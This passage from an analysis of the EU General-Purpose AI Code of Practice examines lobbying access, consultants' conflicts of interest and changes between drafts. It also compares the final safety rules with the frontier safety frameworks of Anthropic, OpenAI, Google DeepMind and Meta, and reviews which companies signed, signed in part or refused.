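Pressure from the US government could have affected the last round of drafting. But in that round the chairs also added the incident deadlines, a firmer stopping rule and access to models with fewer safeguards. The Commission did not pause the duties for general-purpose models, which began to apply on schedule in August. Torchio and Goodger add that the Commission had considered a pause only if there were problems with technical standards.

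### Who could reach the drafters

The companies that the Code would bind had their own meetings with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 15 US companies on the reported list of invitees to the workshops for providers, nearly half of the total. The other 350 or so organisations attended plenaries and working-group meetings, where they could not unmute themselves. They submitted questions in advance through an online platform, and other participants voted on them. The organisers had promised to share the minutes of the provider workshops but, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's sources, did not.

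The organisers held one workshop for civil society, after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a rights organisation, recalled them saying that only minor changes were still possible.

Google made the opposite complaint in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, objecting that other participants "heavily outweighed" the companies developing models. Both complaints can be accurate, since a company may be outnumbered in a plenary of hundreds and still have better access in a workshop of thirty.

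Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, told Kroet that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that everyone could take part "through the same channels". That is hard to reconcile with workshops that only providers could attend. The Commission itself said the drafts reflected the views of both the working groups and the provider workshops. A more convincing defence of the unequal treatment would have been that the AI Act provides for it.

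### What happened after the third draft

The process appears to have become less open in its last months. Experts in the working groups told Torchio and Goodger of a distinct lack of transparency on the Commission's side, which they said began around the third draft. As late as 1 April, the European consumer organisation BEUC welcomed the "openness" shown, in its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025). The deterioration may therefore have been gradual, or more visible to some participants than to others.

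Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) made the most serious allegation about this period in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, published ten days before the final version. They wrote that a few leading US companies had exclusive access to the latest text, as well as bilateral meetings, but cited no document or named witness. Paul Nemitz, a principal adviser at the Commission until he retired that year, may have had good sources. Amin Oueslati works for The Future Society, one of the organisations that had protested against the third draft.

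If only a few companies could read the last version, as alleged, that matters more than the workshops did, because nobody else could answer their comments on its wording. In the earlier rounds, everyone could read the same draft and respond in writing, so civil society could at least see what the companies were objecting to.

After March, the chairs made some changes that favoured the companies and others that did not. They gave more time for Model Reports, made whistleblower protection an example instead of a commitment and stopped naming RAND SL3. But they also restored some weight to discrimination and required companies to look for risks beyond the fixed four. Even if some companies did see the text early, the chairs still added rules the companies disliked.

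### The consultants

The AI Office also hired a consortium to help run the process, made up of the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. Corporate Europe Observatory found commercial ties between each of them and companies that the Code would cover. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024, and Intellera belonged to Accenture, which sells services built on several providers' models. CEPS's corporate members included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

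Soon after publishing their report, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. According to Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, they argued that the Commission should have rejected these contractors because its own tender barred those with conflicting interests. In a 2020 case, the Ombudsman had already warned about giving policy contracts to firms with a stake in the market concerned. The outcome of the 2025 complaint is unclear, so the conflict of interest remains an allegation. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted, said that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest.

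According to insiders, the consultants mostly organised meetings and communications, but they also reviewed or summarised some of the written comments. A biased summary of hundreds of comments could have made an objection look more or less common than it was, and so affected the text without anyone lobbying a chair. There is no evidence that this happened, and the chairs did the drafting themselves.

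### A chair's account of who shaped the text

Alexander Peukert, who co-chaired the group on transparency and copyright, writes that three groups influenced the Code: the chairs, the providers, and the AI Office together with the rest of the Commission. The AI Office gave the chairs legal advice and worked with them constantly to keep the text consistent. He says the member states played a minor role because the AI Board was only just starting work. If so, Google and Microsoft were lobbying ministries that had little direct say in the drafting, which is another reason not to assume that the papers in the German register caused the changes.

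Peukert defends the companies' special access because the duties apply only to them, only they can sign, and they know the technology best. Other participants could also ask a chair for a bilateral meeting. This is a reasonable defence of consulting providers separately, but it doesn't explain why other participants never saw the minutes.

Peukert says the chairs adopted rules that some or even most participants rejected. But Peukert also concludes that the published text already reflected the positions and red lines of all the key actors, because otherwise the signing and approval could not have finished within three weeks.

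The second point is an inference from how quickly everything was settled. Quick signatures show that the companies that signed accepted the final text, but not that they would have rejected a stricter one. Meta's refusal shows that the text did not satisfy every important company. Peukert's evidence is also limited, because Peukert has a chair's interest in the reputation of the process, worked on a different chapter, and signed the chairs' confidentiality declaration.

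Peukert's account points to the Commission as another influence on the Code, besides the companies and the drafters. In February 2025 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden". According to Corporate Europe Observatory, this came a week after criticism from Meta and Google. If the AI Office then advised the chairs to simplify a rule, outsiders could not tell whether it was passing on a company's objection, following the Commission's wider policy of cutting red tape, or giving its honest reading of the law.

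### Other reasons for the same changes

The strongest alternative explanation is that the chairs were keeping the Code within the scope of the law. Article 55 does not mention exploratory research, unreleased algorithmic insights or the publication of risk assessments, and the chairs loosened or removed the rules on all three. Companies argued repeatedly that the Code should not go beyond the text of the Act, and they could be right even though a narrower Code suited them. This explanation works less well for discrimination, because the chairs kept manipulation, which is open to a similar objection.

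The chairs made other cuts because the science was immature. In early 2025 nobody knew how many hours of elicitation were enough, or whether there were enough qualified evaluators to meet a strict rule on outside testing. The chairs kept the requirement for outside evaluators but dropped the one for hours, so how hard a rule was to meet did not determine whether they kept it.

The deadline also mattered. The chairs worked almost entirely online, without pay, and had hundreds of submissions to read. The KPIs look like rules the drafters wrote in a hurry and later regretted. Peukert warns that drafting this fast can produce unclear law. Speed can also make simplification attractive, since a shorter text is easier to finish.

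Simplification was also Commission policy, and the industry associations appealed to it. The April letter called the third draft's reporting obligations "at odds" with the Commission's simplification agenda, and the May statement based its whole argument on that agenda. This makes it difficult to treat simplification as an alternative explanation to lobbying, because a drafter could simplify a rule for good reasons in a political climate that companies had helped to create.

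The chairs also heard demands for stricter rules. CDT warned that the third draft's narrow approach to rights made the Code an international outlier. Seven members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act objected that checks on some of these risks had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

The German think tank cep complained in its *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP* that the chairs had severely restricted external audits and replaced regular reassessments with occasional ones. Cep's Anselm Küsters argued that such loopholes favoured dominant companies, which can more easily carry out audits in-house. The complaint about audits is correct if the third draft is compared with the first, which set an open-ended audit duty, but not if it is compared with the second, which let companies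 avoid outside auditors more easily than the third did.

Several changes in the final Code follow these critics. Companies must look for risks beyond the fixed list, and the list of possible risks includes mental health and the concentration of power. The companies had not asked for either change.

### What a match can prove

A match between a company's demand and a change is weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because companies objected to so much. If they had objected to 80 of 100 measures and the chairs had cut 20 at random, about 16 of the cuts would have matched a company's demand. Campaigners tend to list only the successful demands, which will show a pattern almost whatever the cause. Looking at the refused demands as well, and at how specific the successful ones were, helps to correct for this.

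The joint paper asked the chairs to remove the commitment on Framework reviews, but also to lengthen the interval between reviews from six months to a year. The final Code sets it at 12 months. This suggests that the request may have influenced the drafters, though a year is also the obvious interval for anyone who finds six months too short.

The missing check before internal use is stronger evidence of pressure. In the joint paper, the companies called rules on internal deployment "disproportionate", and the final Code no longer requires a full assessment before a company's own staff use a model. Other explanations fit poorly, because the Act's recitals support early checks, companies run the same tests before sale anyway, and no critic outside industry seems to have wanted the change. The chairs also extended the stopping rule to internal use, so they can't have dropped the check because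 they thought the Act's duties apply only once a company sells a model.

In their notes to the second draft, the chairs attributed both the looser rules on publication and the later deadline for Model Reports to companies' objections. This is the most direct evidence of the companies' influence, and it shows that their objections had caused at least some of the weakening by December 2024. The chairs gave no comparable explanations for most later changes, so the case that companies caused those changes rests on timing and wording.

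Even if company objections caused a change, the chairs may have either given way or changed their minds. One way to judge is to ask whether they would probably have made the same change if an academic had raised the objection. They almost certainly would have changed the engineering-hours target, because it was badly designed. They probably would not have allowed Model Reports to arrive after a model's release, since an independent expert would have little reason to want the regulator to receive the evidence that late. Most of the other changes fall somewhere between these two.

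The evidence is weakest on whether the chairs wanted to win signatures. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that some in the EU had made big companies' signatures the "currency" of the Code's success, which let companies dilute the text by threatening not to sign. A civil-society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the drafters wanted to give companies "enough to get them to sign". Both accounts come from outsiders, but they are plausible because a code that nobody signed would have been an embarrassment. No public document by a chair or the AI Office links a particular change to a signature.

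The industry also appears to have objected more strongly to the copyright chapter than to the safety chapter. A person working on AI governance at a non-profit told the campaigners that the industry's resistance to outside evaluation and risk mitigation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, called copyright the "make or break" chapter. If signatures depended mainly on copyright, the chairs of the safety groups had less reason to weaken their own chapter to get them, and the weakening of that chapter needs another explanation.

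## How the Code compares with what companies already did

The Code could be weaker than its drafts and still require more of a developer than that developer was already doing. For the minimum level of safety across companies, comparing the Code with existing practice matters more than comparing it with its drafts, because a rule that the leading companies already followed can be new to those that lag behind.

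Leading developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Twelve of them later published policies for managing catastrophic risks, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). These voluntary safety frameworks were forerunners of the Safety and Security Framework that the Code requires.

### Precedents for the third draft

In spring 2025 Lily Stelling and colleagues compared the third draft with company documents in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (2025). They searched safety frameworks, model cards and other public documents from more than a dozen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. For most measures under the sixteen commitments for models with systemic risk, they found relevant passages from at least five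 companies.

Most of the duties the chairs wrote therefore had some precedent. But the study collected passages that were relevant to a measure, even if they didn't match it. In its framework, for example, Google DeepMind writes that it "may use additional external evaluators", which is relevant to a rule on outside testing but commits the company to nothing. A count of precedents can thus make a firm rule look closer to existing practice than it is. Stelling and colleagues also warned that their study was not an indication of legal compliance.

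A second limit is that this section compares the Code with what companies said they would do, which probably makes the companies look better than they are. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out that outsiders often can't tell whether a company follows its own framework.

### Which risks the frameworks covered

The frameworks in force when the chairs finished the Code included Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), and Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025). xAI had only a draft, dated February 2025, which applied to future models. It had promised to finish the draft within three months but had not done so when the Code came out.

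Each of these four frameworks sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, much like the Code's risk tiers. The Code requires tiers for all four of its fixed risks, but none of the frameworks had thresholds for all four risks.

| Fixed risk in the Code | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Thresholds | Thresholds for chemical and biological only | Threshold | Thresholds for chemical and biological only |
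| Cyber offence | Under assessment, no threshold | Thresholds | Thresholds | Thresholds |
| Loss of control | Thresholds for automated AI research | Thresholds for AI self-improvement | Exploratory thresholds for models that could undermine human control | None |
| Harmful manipulation | None | None; dropped in April 2025 | None | None |

Manipulation is the clearest case of the Code going beyond what any of the four companies was already doing. OpenAI had tracked persuasion in its earlier framework but moved it out three months before the final Code, saying it did not meet the company's definition of severe harm, which was thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic wrote that it did not yet understand persuasive models well enough to make commitments about them. Microsoft asked the chairs to take manipulation off the list.

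Two of the companies have since widened the range of risks their frameworks cover. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (April 2026) includes harmful manipulation, and a later framework from Meta adds loss of control. Meta did not sign the Code, so signing can't be the only reason companies widen their frameworks.

### Five duties on one scale

| Duty | Most demanding of the four policies | Least demanding of the four policies | Final Code | Where the Code falls |
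|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Anthropic: pause training, withdraw the model or delete its weights | Google DeepMind: a hold on development "may" follow | No development, sale or use unless the company judges the risks acceptable | Near the top, but the company defines "acceptable" |
| Protecting weights | Anthropic: most attackers without state backing, once a model passes a threshold | Meta: what is "commercially practicable", even at critical risk | Skilled non-state attackers and insiders, for almost every model in scope | At or above the top |
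| Outside evaluation | OpenAI: third-party tests if it thinks them warranted and they are feasible | Google DeepMind: "may" use outside evaluators | Required for each systemic risk, with two exemptions | Above all four |
| Publication | Anthropic: summaries of its reports for each model it deploys | Google DeepMind: no promise to publish results | Summaries if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | Below Anthropic and OpenAI |
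| Incident reporting | Anthropic: drills and internal procedures, no deadline for telling a regulator | Google DeepMind: aims to tell governments about dangerous capabilities, not harm done | Report to the AI Office within 2 to 15 days | Above all four |

xAI is missing from the table because its draft did not yet bind it to anything.

### When to stop

All four companies had published some kind of stopping rule. OpenAI's was the bluntest. If a model reaches a "Critical" capability, the company will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. But the Critical level is extreme. In biology, a model reaches it by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or by completing the engineering of a biological threat with no human involved. For the lower "High" level, OpenAI promises safeguards before release and security controls during development.

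Anthropic made the strongest commitments for cases where it could not put in place the required safeguards or interim measures that gave the same assurance. It promised to withdraw the model from use and, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It also promised to pause training any model at least as capable until its security was good enough. It expected to need these steps rarely.

Meta promised to stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" one of its catastrophic scenarios and Meta could not reduce the risk. That condition is hard to meet, and the halt could be reversed. Meta would look for other obstacles between the scenario and the catastrophe, and if it found any, it would rewrite the scenario and reassess the model. Google DeepMind promised to delay general release until an internal governance body finds the safety case adequate. On further development, it wrote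 only that its response might include a pause.

The Code's rule is broader than any of these because it applies to use as well as development and sale, and to every systemic risk the company identifies. The Code also requires a safety margin to allow for problems such as weak testing or safeguards that attackers get around, but it sets no figure for that margin (Samwald et al.).

The rule's weak point is the word "acceptable". METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, noted in its comparison of company policies that there is no consensus on what an acceptable level of risk is. The frameworks show how far apart the answers can be. Suppose a new model gives a biology student significant help in making a known pathogen, and a rival's model already gives the same help:

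- Anthropic compares the student's chances with what online resources offered in 2023.
- OpenAI compares them with the tools available in 2021.
- Google DeepMind compares them with using no generative AI.
- Meta considers whether its own model uniquely enables the harm.

Under the first three tests, the rival's model makes no difference, and the new model probably crosses the threshold. Under Meta's test, the rival's model could keep Meta's model below the critical level. A company could probably defend any of the four baselines under the Code, which requires measurable and justified tiers but does not set a baseline. The Code therefore requires each company to stop at its own threshold but does not make the thresholds more alike.

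### Protecting the weights

The frameworks require strong security for models with dangerous capabilities. Anthropic used two security levels. The lower one, which covered all its models when its policy took effect on 14 May 2025, is meant to stop most opportunistic attackers. The higher one is meant to stop criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and state programmes that aren't specifically targeting the company. Anthropic expected the higher level to require 5 to 10 per cent of its staff, and first applied it to Claude Opus 4 later in May.

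Google DeepMind recommended RAND's second security level (SL2) for models that could help a poorly resourced group cause mass casualties, reasoning that such a group would be unlikely to succeed in stealing the model. It recommended SL3 only for models that could substantially speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it completely. All of these recommendations were for the whole industry. OpenAI listed controls, including independent audits, but did not specify which attackers they should withstand. In its draft, xAI said it intended to keep its Grok model safe from a motivated non-state attacker.

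The Code requires companies to protect every model with systemic risk against skilled non-state attackers, unless a more capable model is openly downloadable. Companies may phase in the safeguards, but the requirement still goes beyond what Google DeepMind recommended for a model that could assist in a biological attack. The chairs adopted it after removing the SL3 security level from the text.

The Code is stricter on insiders than Anthropic, the strictest of the four companies. Anthropic's higher standard did not cover "sophisticated" insiders, meaning people who have standing access to the systems that process the weights or can request access. The Code's definition of insider threats includes senior members of the research team and the AI models themselves.

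The Code's security rules stop applying to a model once its weights become public. For a developer such as Meta, which planned to keep releasing models openly, they matter mainly in the months before release.

### Outside evaluators

None of the four companies had promised what the Code now requires. OpenAI came closest, but it would bring in third parties only if it decided a release warranted deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". Anthropic committed to seeking input from outside experts while designing and running its assessments, which could mean a conversation instead of a test. Meta would involve external experts in red teaming (simulated attacks) "when appropriate", and argued that open release lets anyone examine its models. It does, but only after the company can no longer recall them.

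The gap helps explain why Microsoft and the trade associations fought so hard over this rule. It also weakens the claim that the least willing company determined how strict the whole text was, because the chairs made this duty stricter than the policy of even the most willing of the four companies.

The Code falls short of the best practice on outside checks of whether companies follow their own safety policies. Anthropic promised to have a third party check about once a year whether it had followed the main procedures in its policy, and *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* reports a similar commitment from G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi. The third draft mentioned such reviews. Under the final Code, companies assess their own adherence, and Samwald and colleagues mention outside assurance only where it is available or appropriate. An outside evaluator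 will test the model, but perhaps nobody outside the company will check whether its staff followed the Framework when they acted on the results.

### Publication and incident reports

The Code falls furthest below companies' existing commitments on publication. Anthropic promised to publish summaries of its capability and safeguards reports whenever it deployed a model, along with some information about internal reports that it had broken its own policy. OpenAI promised to publish the scope of its testing, the results for each risk it tracks and its reasons for releasing the model. Both kept the right to remove sensitive details, but unlike the Code, neither made publication depend on whether it was "necessary".

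The Code adds little to what the public can learn about models, but it adds a lot to what regulators receive. Anthropic had committed to notifying the US government when a model needed stronger protection, and Google DeepMind "aimed" to share information with governments if a model posed a serious risk it had not dealt with. Under the Code, a company gives the AI Office a full report on each model, whether or not it thinks the model is dangerous.

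Incident deadlines had no real precedent in these policies. Anthropic's policy covers drills for stolen weights and severe jailbreaks, and OpenAI's covers round-the-clock security staff and channels to the police, but neither sets a time limit for telling a regulator that a model has contributed to a death. Safety frameworks may be the wrong place to look for such a promise. The AI Act would have required these companies to report "without undue delay" anyway, so the Code adds only a specific number of days.

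### A change Anthropic had already made

The companies' frameworks may also help explain why the numeric targets disappeared from the Code. In October 2024, a month before the Code's first draft, Anthropic revised its policy and dropped several figures, including commitments to spend 1 per cent of compute on elicitation and to keep a sixfold buffer between its tests and a dangerous threshold. It replaced the elicitation figure with a requirement to match the effort of likely attackers, because specific methods "may become outdated". It also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led its teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality.

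The chairs followed much the same path with their own elicitation target and with the interval between Framework reviews.

Anthropic abandoned its own fixed targets before the Code's first draft, which is fairly good evidence that the companies' objection to such targets was sincere. It doesn't show that the change was harmless, because Anthropic had its own reasons to prefer flexible rules and companies often consider inconvenient targets outdated. But the chairs could have arrived at the final wording by reading Anthropic's change log, without trying to win signatures.

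### A compliance tool or a higher bar

Two research institutes disagree about how far the Code goes beyond what companies already did. The Ada Lovelace Institute wrote in March 2025 that the third draft "largely draws on" companies' existing practices and on international commitments they should already be meeting, and would therefore do little to raise standards. CSET (2025) wrote in July that the final chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices".

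The two analyses disagree partly because they covered different versions of the Code. The incident deadlines and the firm stopping rule came after March. The analyses also compared the Code with different sets of companies. Its requirements to write a framework, set tiers and report on each model do restate what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published. But CSET was looking at the industry as a whole, and cited one assessment in which fewer than half of the companies reviewed reported substantive testing for dangers such as bioterrorism. A rule copied from Anthropic is a large change for a company that ran no such tests.

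The Ada Lovelace Institute saw "considerable value" in turning scattered practices into one shared standard. The strongest reason to agree is that a company can withdraw a voluntary promise without asking anyone. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025. In May, Anthropic widened the group of insiders that its higher security standard did not cover, previously only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic (2026) then replaced the whole policy with a new version. A signatory can also rewrite its Framework, but it must record what it changed and why, give the AI Office the new text within five business days, and keep tiers for all four fixed risks.

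But a shared standard can also lead companies to do no more than it requires. A company under pressure to cut costs could drop its yearly compliance review or its public summaries and still follow the Code. The Ada Lovelace Institute welcomed the third draft's recommendation of regular updates for this reason, hoping that each revision would strengthen the Code.

### Promises that depend on rivals

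Three of the frameworks contain a clause under which a company's safeguards could depend on what other developers do. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, since its own contribution to the risk would then be small. OpenAI reserved a similar right, provided it admitted the change publicly, did not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stayed more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind wrote that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

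The clauses are candid and follow from the same logic as the safety floor. They also mean that a careless developer can do damage both through its own model and by freeing its competitors from their promises. If the Code makes the least careful developer do more for safety, it also makes it harder for the others to invoke these clauses.

The chairs did not copy the clauses into the Code, but they kept a narrower version of the idea in the security exemption for models weaker than a freely downloadable one. As a result, whichever company is most willing to give its model away partly determines which models must meet the security requirements.

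## Who signed, who signed in part and who refused

The Commission published its first list of signatories on 1 August 2025, 22 days after the final Code. It shows which companies had signed the Code, whose safety rules the chairs may have softened to win signatures.

According to the European Commission, 26 companies had signed the whole Code by 4 August, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta signed no part of the Code, and neither did any Chinese developer.

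| Company | What it signed | Announced | Main reason it gave | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Everything | 11 July | The Code reinforces safety measures it already had | Compliance should be simpler for start-ups |
| Anthropic | Everything | By 30 July | The Code sets a baseline for transparency about risks | Rules must stay flexible |
| Google | Everything | 30 July | It hopes the Code will help Europeans get good AI tools | Copyright, slower approvals, exposure of trade secrets |
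| Microsoft | Everything | 31 July | Trust in its models and support for European AI | The AI Act needs simplifying |
| xAI | Safety and Security only | 31 July | It supports AI safety | The other chapters harm innovation |
| Meta | Nothing | 18 July | Legal uncertainty; measures beyond the AI Act | Europe is on "the wrong path" |

### The companies that signed everything

Mistral was the first leading developer to commit, and OpenAI followed the day after the code was published, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025). In *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, OpenAI made its signature conditional on the AI Board approving "the current version", which protected it against late changes.

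OpenAI presented the Code as a continuation of what it already did, citing its Preparedness Framework, system cards and network of outside testers. This was only partly right, because the framework did not promise outside tests for each risk and had stopped covering persuasion three months earlier. Most of the statement was about business. OpenAI announced a European campaign for data centres and said it had submitted expressions of interest in joining the EU's AI gigafactories, a programme of large computing centres. A company that wants a part in public projects has reasons to please the Commission regardless of how the chairs worded a safety measure.

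Anthropic came closest to discussing the safety text. It wrote that the Code's mandatory frameworks set a baseline and build on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. It also argued that rules must stay flexible, citing its recent update on which attackers its higher security standard covers.

That example counts against the view that companies signed only what suited them. The update had excluded more insiders from the threats Anthropic's standard covers, while the Code requires protection against insiders. In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025), the founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, suspected that Anthropic made the change partly because insiders had proved harder to guard against than it expected. If so, Anthropic agreed within about two months to a requirement it had just found too difficult.

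Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google and Alphabet, announced in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that Google would sign. Walker wrote that the final text was closer to Europe's economic goals "than where it began" and thanked the drafters for the chance to comment. No other large signatory came as close to acknowledging that the code had changed in its favor, though Walker did not name a safety rule that had changed. Google was still concerned about departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals and requirements that expose trade secrets. It could have opted out of the copyright chapter but signed the full code, according to MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025).

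Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters on 18 July that the company would probably sign but still had to read the documents (Foo, *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines*). He also welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement with industry. Two weeks later Nanna-Louise Linde, who runs Microsoft's European government affairs, confirmed the signature in a statement quoted by CIO Dive (2025). Linde wanted to build trust in Microsoft's models and show that the company complied with EU law. Microsoft signed even though the chairs had fully met only one of the five safety objections it raised in February.

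The safety rules cover fewer companies than the count of 26 signatories suggests. The list includes small firms such as Lawise, Accexible and Open Hippo. The European Commission lets companies without systemic-risk models sign the Safety and Security chapter voluntarily, provided they specify which of their models will follow it. Probably fewer than ten of the 27 companies, counting xAI, are ones the chapter was written to constrain.

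### The absence of Chinese developers

TechInformed noted at the time that the list contained no Chinese companies. Their absence is harder to interpret than Meta's public refusal. A developer may not have signed because it doesn't offer its models in the EU, because its models fall below the threshold for systemic risk, because it plans to show compliance in another way, or because it doesn't expect the AI Office to pursue it.

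A Chinese developer not signing matters as much for minimum safety standards as an American one not signing, if its models are as capable and Europeans can use them. The AI Act applies to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based.

The lack of Chinese signatures also bears on the charge that the chairs set the Code at a level the least willing company would accept. The public lobbying record is almost entirely American and European, and nothing in it suggests that the chairs relaxed a rule to attract a Chinese signature. If they made concessions to reluctant companies, they made them to companies that took part.

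### How xAI could sign one chapter

On 31 July xAI announced that it "supports AI safety" and would sign the Safety and Security chapter. In the same statement, quoted in Shah's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, the company called other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions clear over-reach.

A company could sign part of the Code only because it had been split into three separate chapters. Peukert, the co-chair for copyright, writes that the working groups' drafting styles had diverged by the third draft, and that the AI Office had dropped its original plan for a chair to coordinate them all.

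On 17 July, a week after the code's publication, the Commission confirmed that companies could choose which chapters to adopt (Bertuzzi 2025, *AI model providers told they can opt out*).

Peukert asks whether the AI Act allows this, which depends on whether the drafters produced one code or three. A company can plainly sign one of three codes and ignore the others. If there is only one, the authorities could treat partial reliance on it as insufficient. The evidence points both ways:

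- The Commission spoke of a single code throughout the drafting, and each chapter refers to "this Code".
- The signature form commits a company to the Code as published on 10 July, but it also reserves the right to opt out.
- The Commission's guidelines treat an opt-out from a chapter as possible and state what the company loses by it.

Article 56(7) of the Act lets a provider whose models carry no systemic risk limit itself to the duties in Article 53, which concern documentation and copyright. The Act has no rule for other partial commitments, such as that of xAI, which accepted the systemic-risk duties but not the others. Peukert reasons that if the Commission accepts xAI's choice, it should also accept a company that signs only the Transparency chapter or only the Copyright chapter, so the Code is in practice three separate codes.

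Peukert doubts that the EU's Court of Justice will decide the point. Companies that signed are unlikely to argue that the document they rely on lacks a legal basis, and no dispute arises while the Commission accepts partial signatures. That seems right, since the arrangement suits everyone who could easily challenge it.

Because companies could sign individual chapters, the AI Office gained xAI's signature on the safety chapter without weakening any safety measure. If the Code had been all-or-nothing, xAI would probably have refused to sign, because it considered the copyright rules over-reach. However, xAI's commitments do not extend to the other two chapters. Giulio Uras, an Italian lawyer quoted in *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook* (Jackson, 2025), warned that a voluntary code fosters "fragmented compliance strategies".

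The Commission did not confirm that companies could sign chapter by chapter until the chairs had finished. During the drafting, a company could still plausibly threaten to reject the whole code over a bad copyright chapter, and the chairs of the safety groups may have worried that it would. Announcing the option earlier would have weakened that threat.

### Meta's refusal

The day after the Commission's confirmation, Meta announced that it would not sign. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that the Code "introduces a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and contains measures that go far beyond the scope of the AI Act. He also warned that this over-reach would "throttle" the development and deployment of the most advanced models in Europe (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*).

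Kaplan did not name any measure he thought went too far, so his objection is hard to test. Some measures, such as the requirement for outside evaluators, go beyond the wording of Article 55, but the Code's purpose is to spell out what that wording requires.

Since Meta could have signed any chapter on its own, its refusal covers all three, and copyright alone cannot explain it. MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025) makes the same observation about the timing. Several explanations remain:

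- Meta disliked the safety rules. Its own framework had thresholds for only two of the four fixed risks, and the Code required outside tests before release from a company that planned to keep releasing models openly.
- It feared that a signature would be read as agreeing that the Act requires everything in the Code.
- It objected to the Act itself.

Kaplan's statement gives some evidence of an objection to the Act, since it sided with a group of 45 European companies. According to Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), the heads of leading European companies had asked in early July for a two-year pause in applying the Act and the Code. The chairs could not have met that demand by rewording the Code.

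Meta's language had also barely changed. It called the second draft "regulatory overreach" early in 2025 and the final text "over-reach" in July, after the chairs had dropped the KPIs, loosened the rules on publication and taken discrimination off the fixed list. Either those changes did not address Meta's objections, or the chairs could not have written a text that Meta would sign.

Meta rejected the general-purpose code but announced in July 2026 that it would sign a separate EU code on marking and labelling AI-generated content, while warning against additional regulatory complexity (Reinisch, 2026, *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*). About 190 organisations had signed that code by the end of the month, according to the European Commission. The two codes cover different duties, so a company can accept one and reject the other without contradiction (PPC Land,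 2026). Meta's differing decisions suggest that it weighs each code separately and found the general-purpose one too costly or too uncertain, but they don't show whether the safety chapter was the reason.

### What the signatures reveal about the safety text

xAI's choice is the best evidence that the safety chapter was not what kept companies away. Its only safety framework was still a draft for future models, and Campos believed, without being certain, that it contained no commitment to stop. Yet xAI accepted a chapter with a firm stopping rule, four compulsory risks and outside testing. The only partial signatory on the Commission's list left out everything except safety, and no company on it did the opposite.

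xAI may have signed only the safety chapter because the chairs had made its rules so mild that even a company with no finished framework could accept them. Or it may have wanted serious safety rules, or at least not minded them, and objected strongly only to the copyright and transparency chapters. The texts somewhat support the second explanation, since the safety chapter requires much more than xAI was doing. But a company that expects little enforcement has little to lose by signing demanding rules, and it can withdraw its signature at any time.

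No company signed everything except the safety chapter, but this is weaker evidence of support for that chapter than it seems. A company that refused only that chapter would have had to tell the public that safety was the one thing it would not promise. Some full signatories may have disliked the chapter and signed it to avoid that embarrassment.

The industry's warnings did not reliably predict who would sign. When the Code was published, Agence Europe reported that Google was undecided. CCIA Europe, whose members include Google, Amazon and Meta, complained that the Code "still imposes a disproportionate burden" and that, without improvements, companies that signed would be worse off than those that did not. Google and Amazon signed within three weeks, although the text had not changed.

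Companies also had reasons to sign that didn't depend on the code's wording. Chatham House concluded that many signed to avoid the risk of non-compliance or damage to their reputations. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. If there was that much pressure to sign, the chairs needed to concede less than they might have thought.

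A signature shows that a company accepted the text, but not how much stricter a text it would have signed. Google might have signed the second draft, including its KPIs, or it might have refused to sign over one more duty to publish. The public record contains no case of a company rejecting one version of the safety text and accepting a softer one.

### An illustration of strictness and coverage

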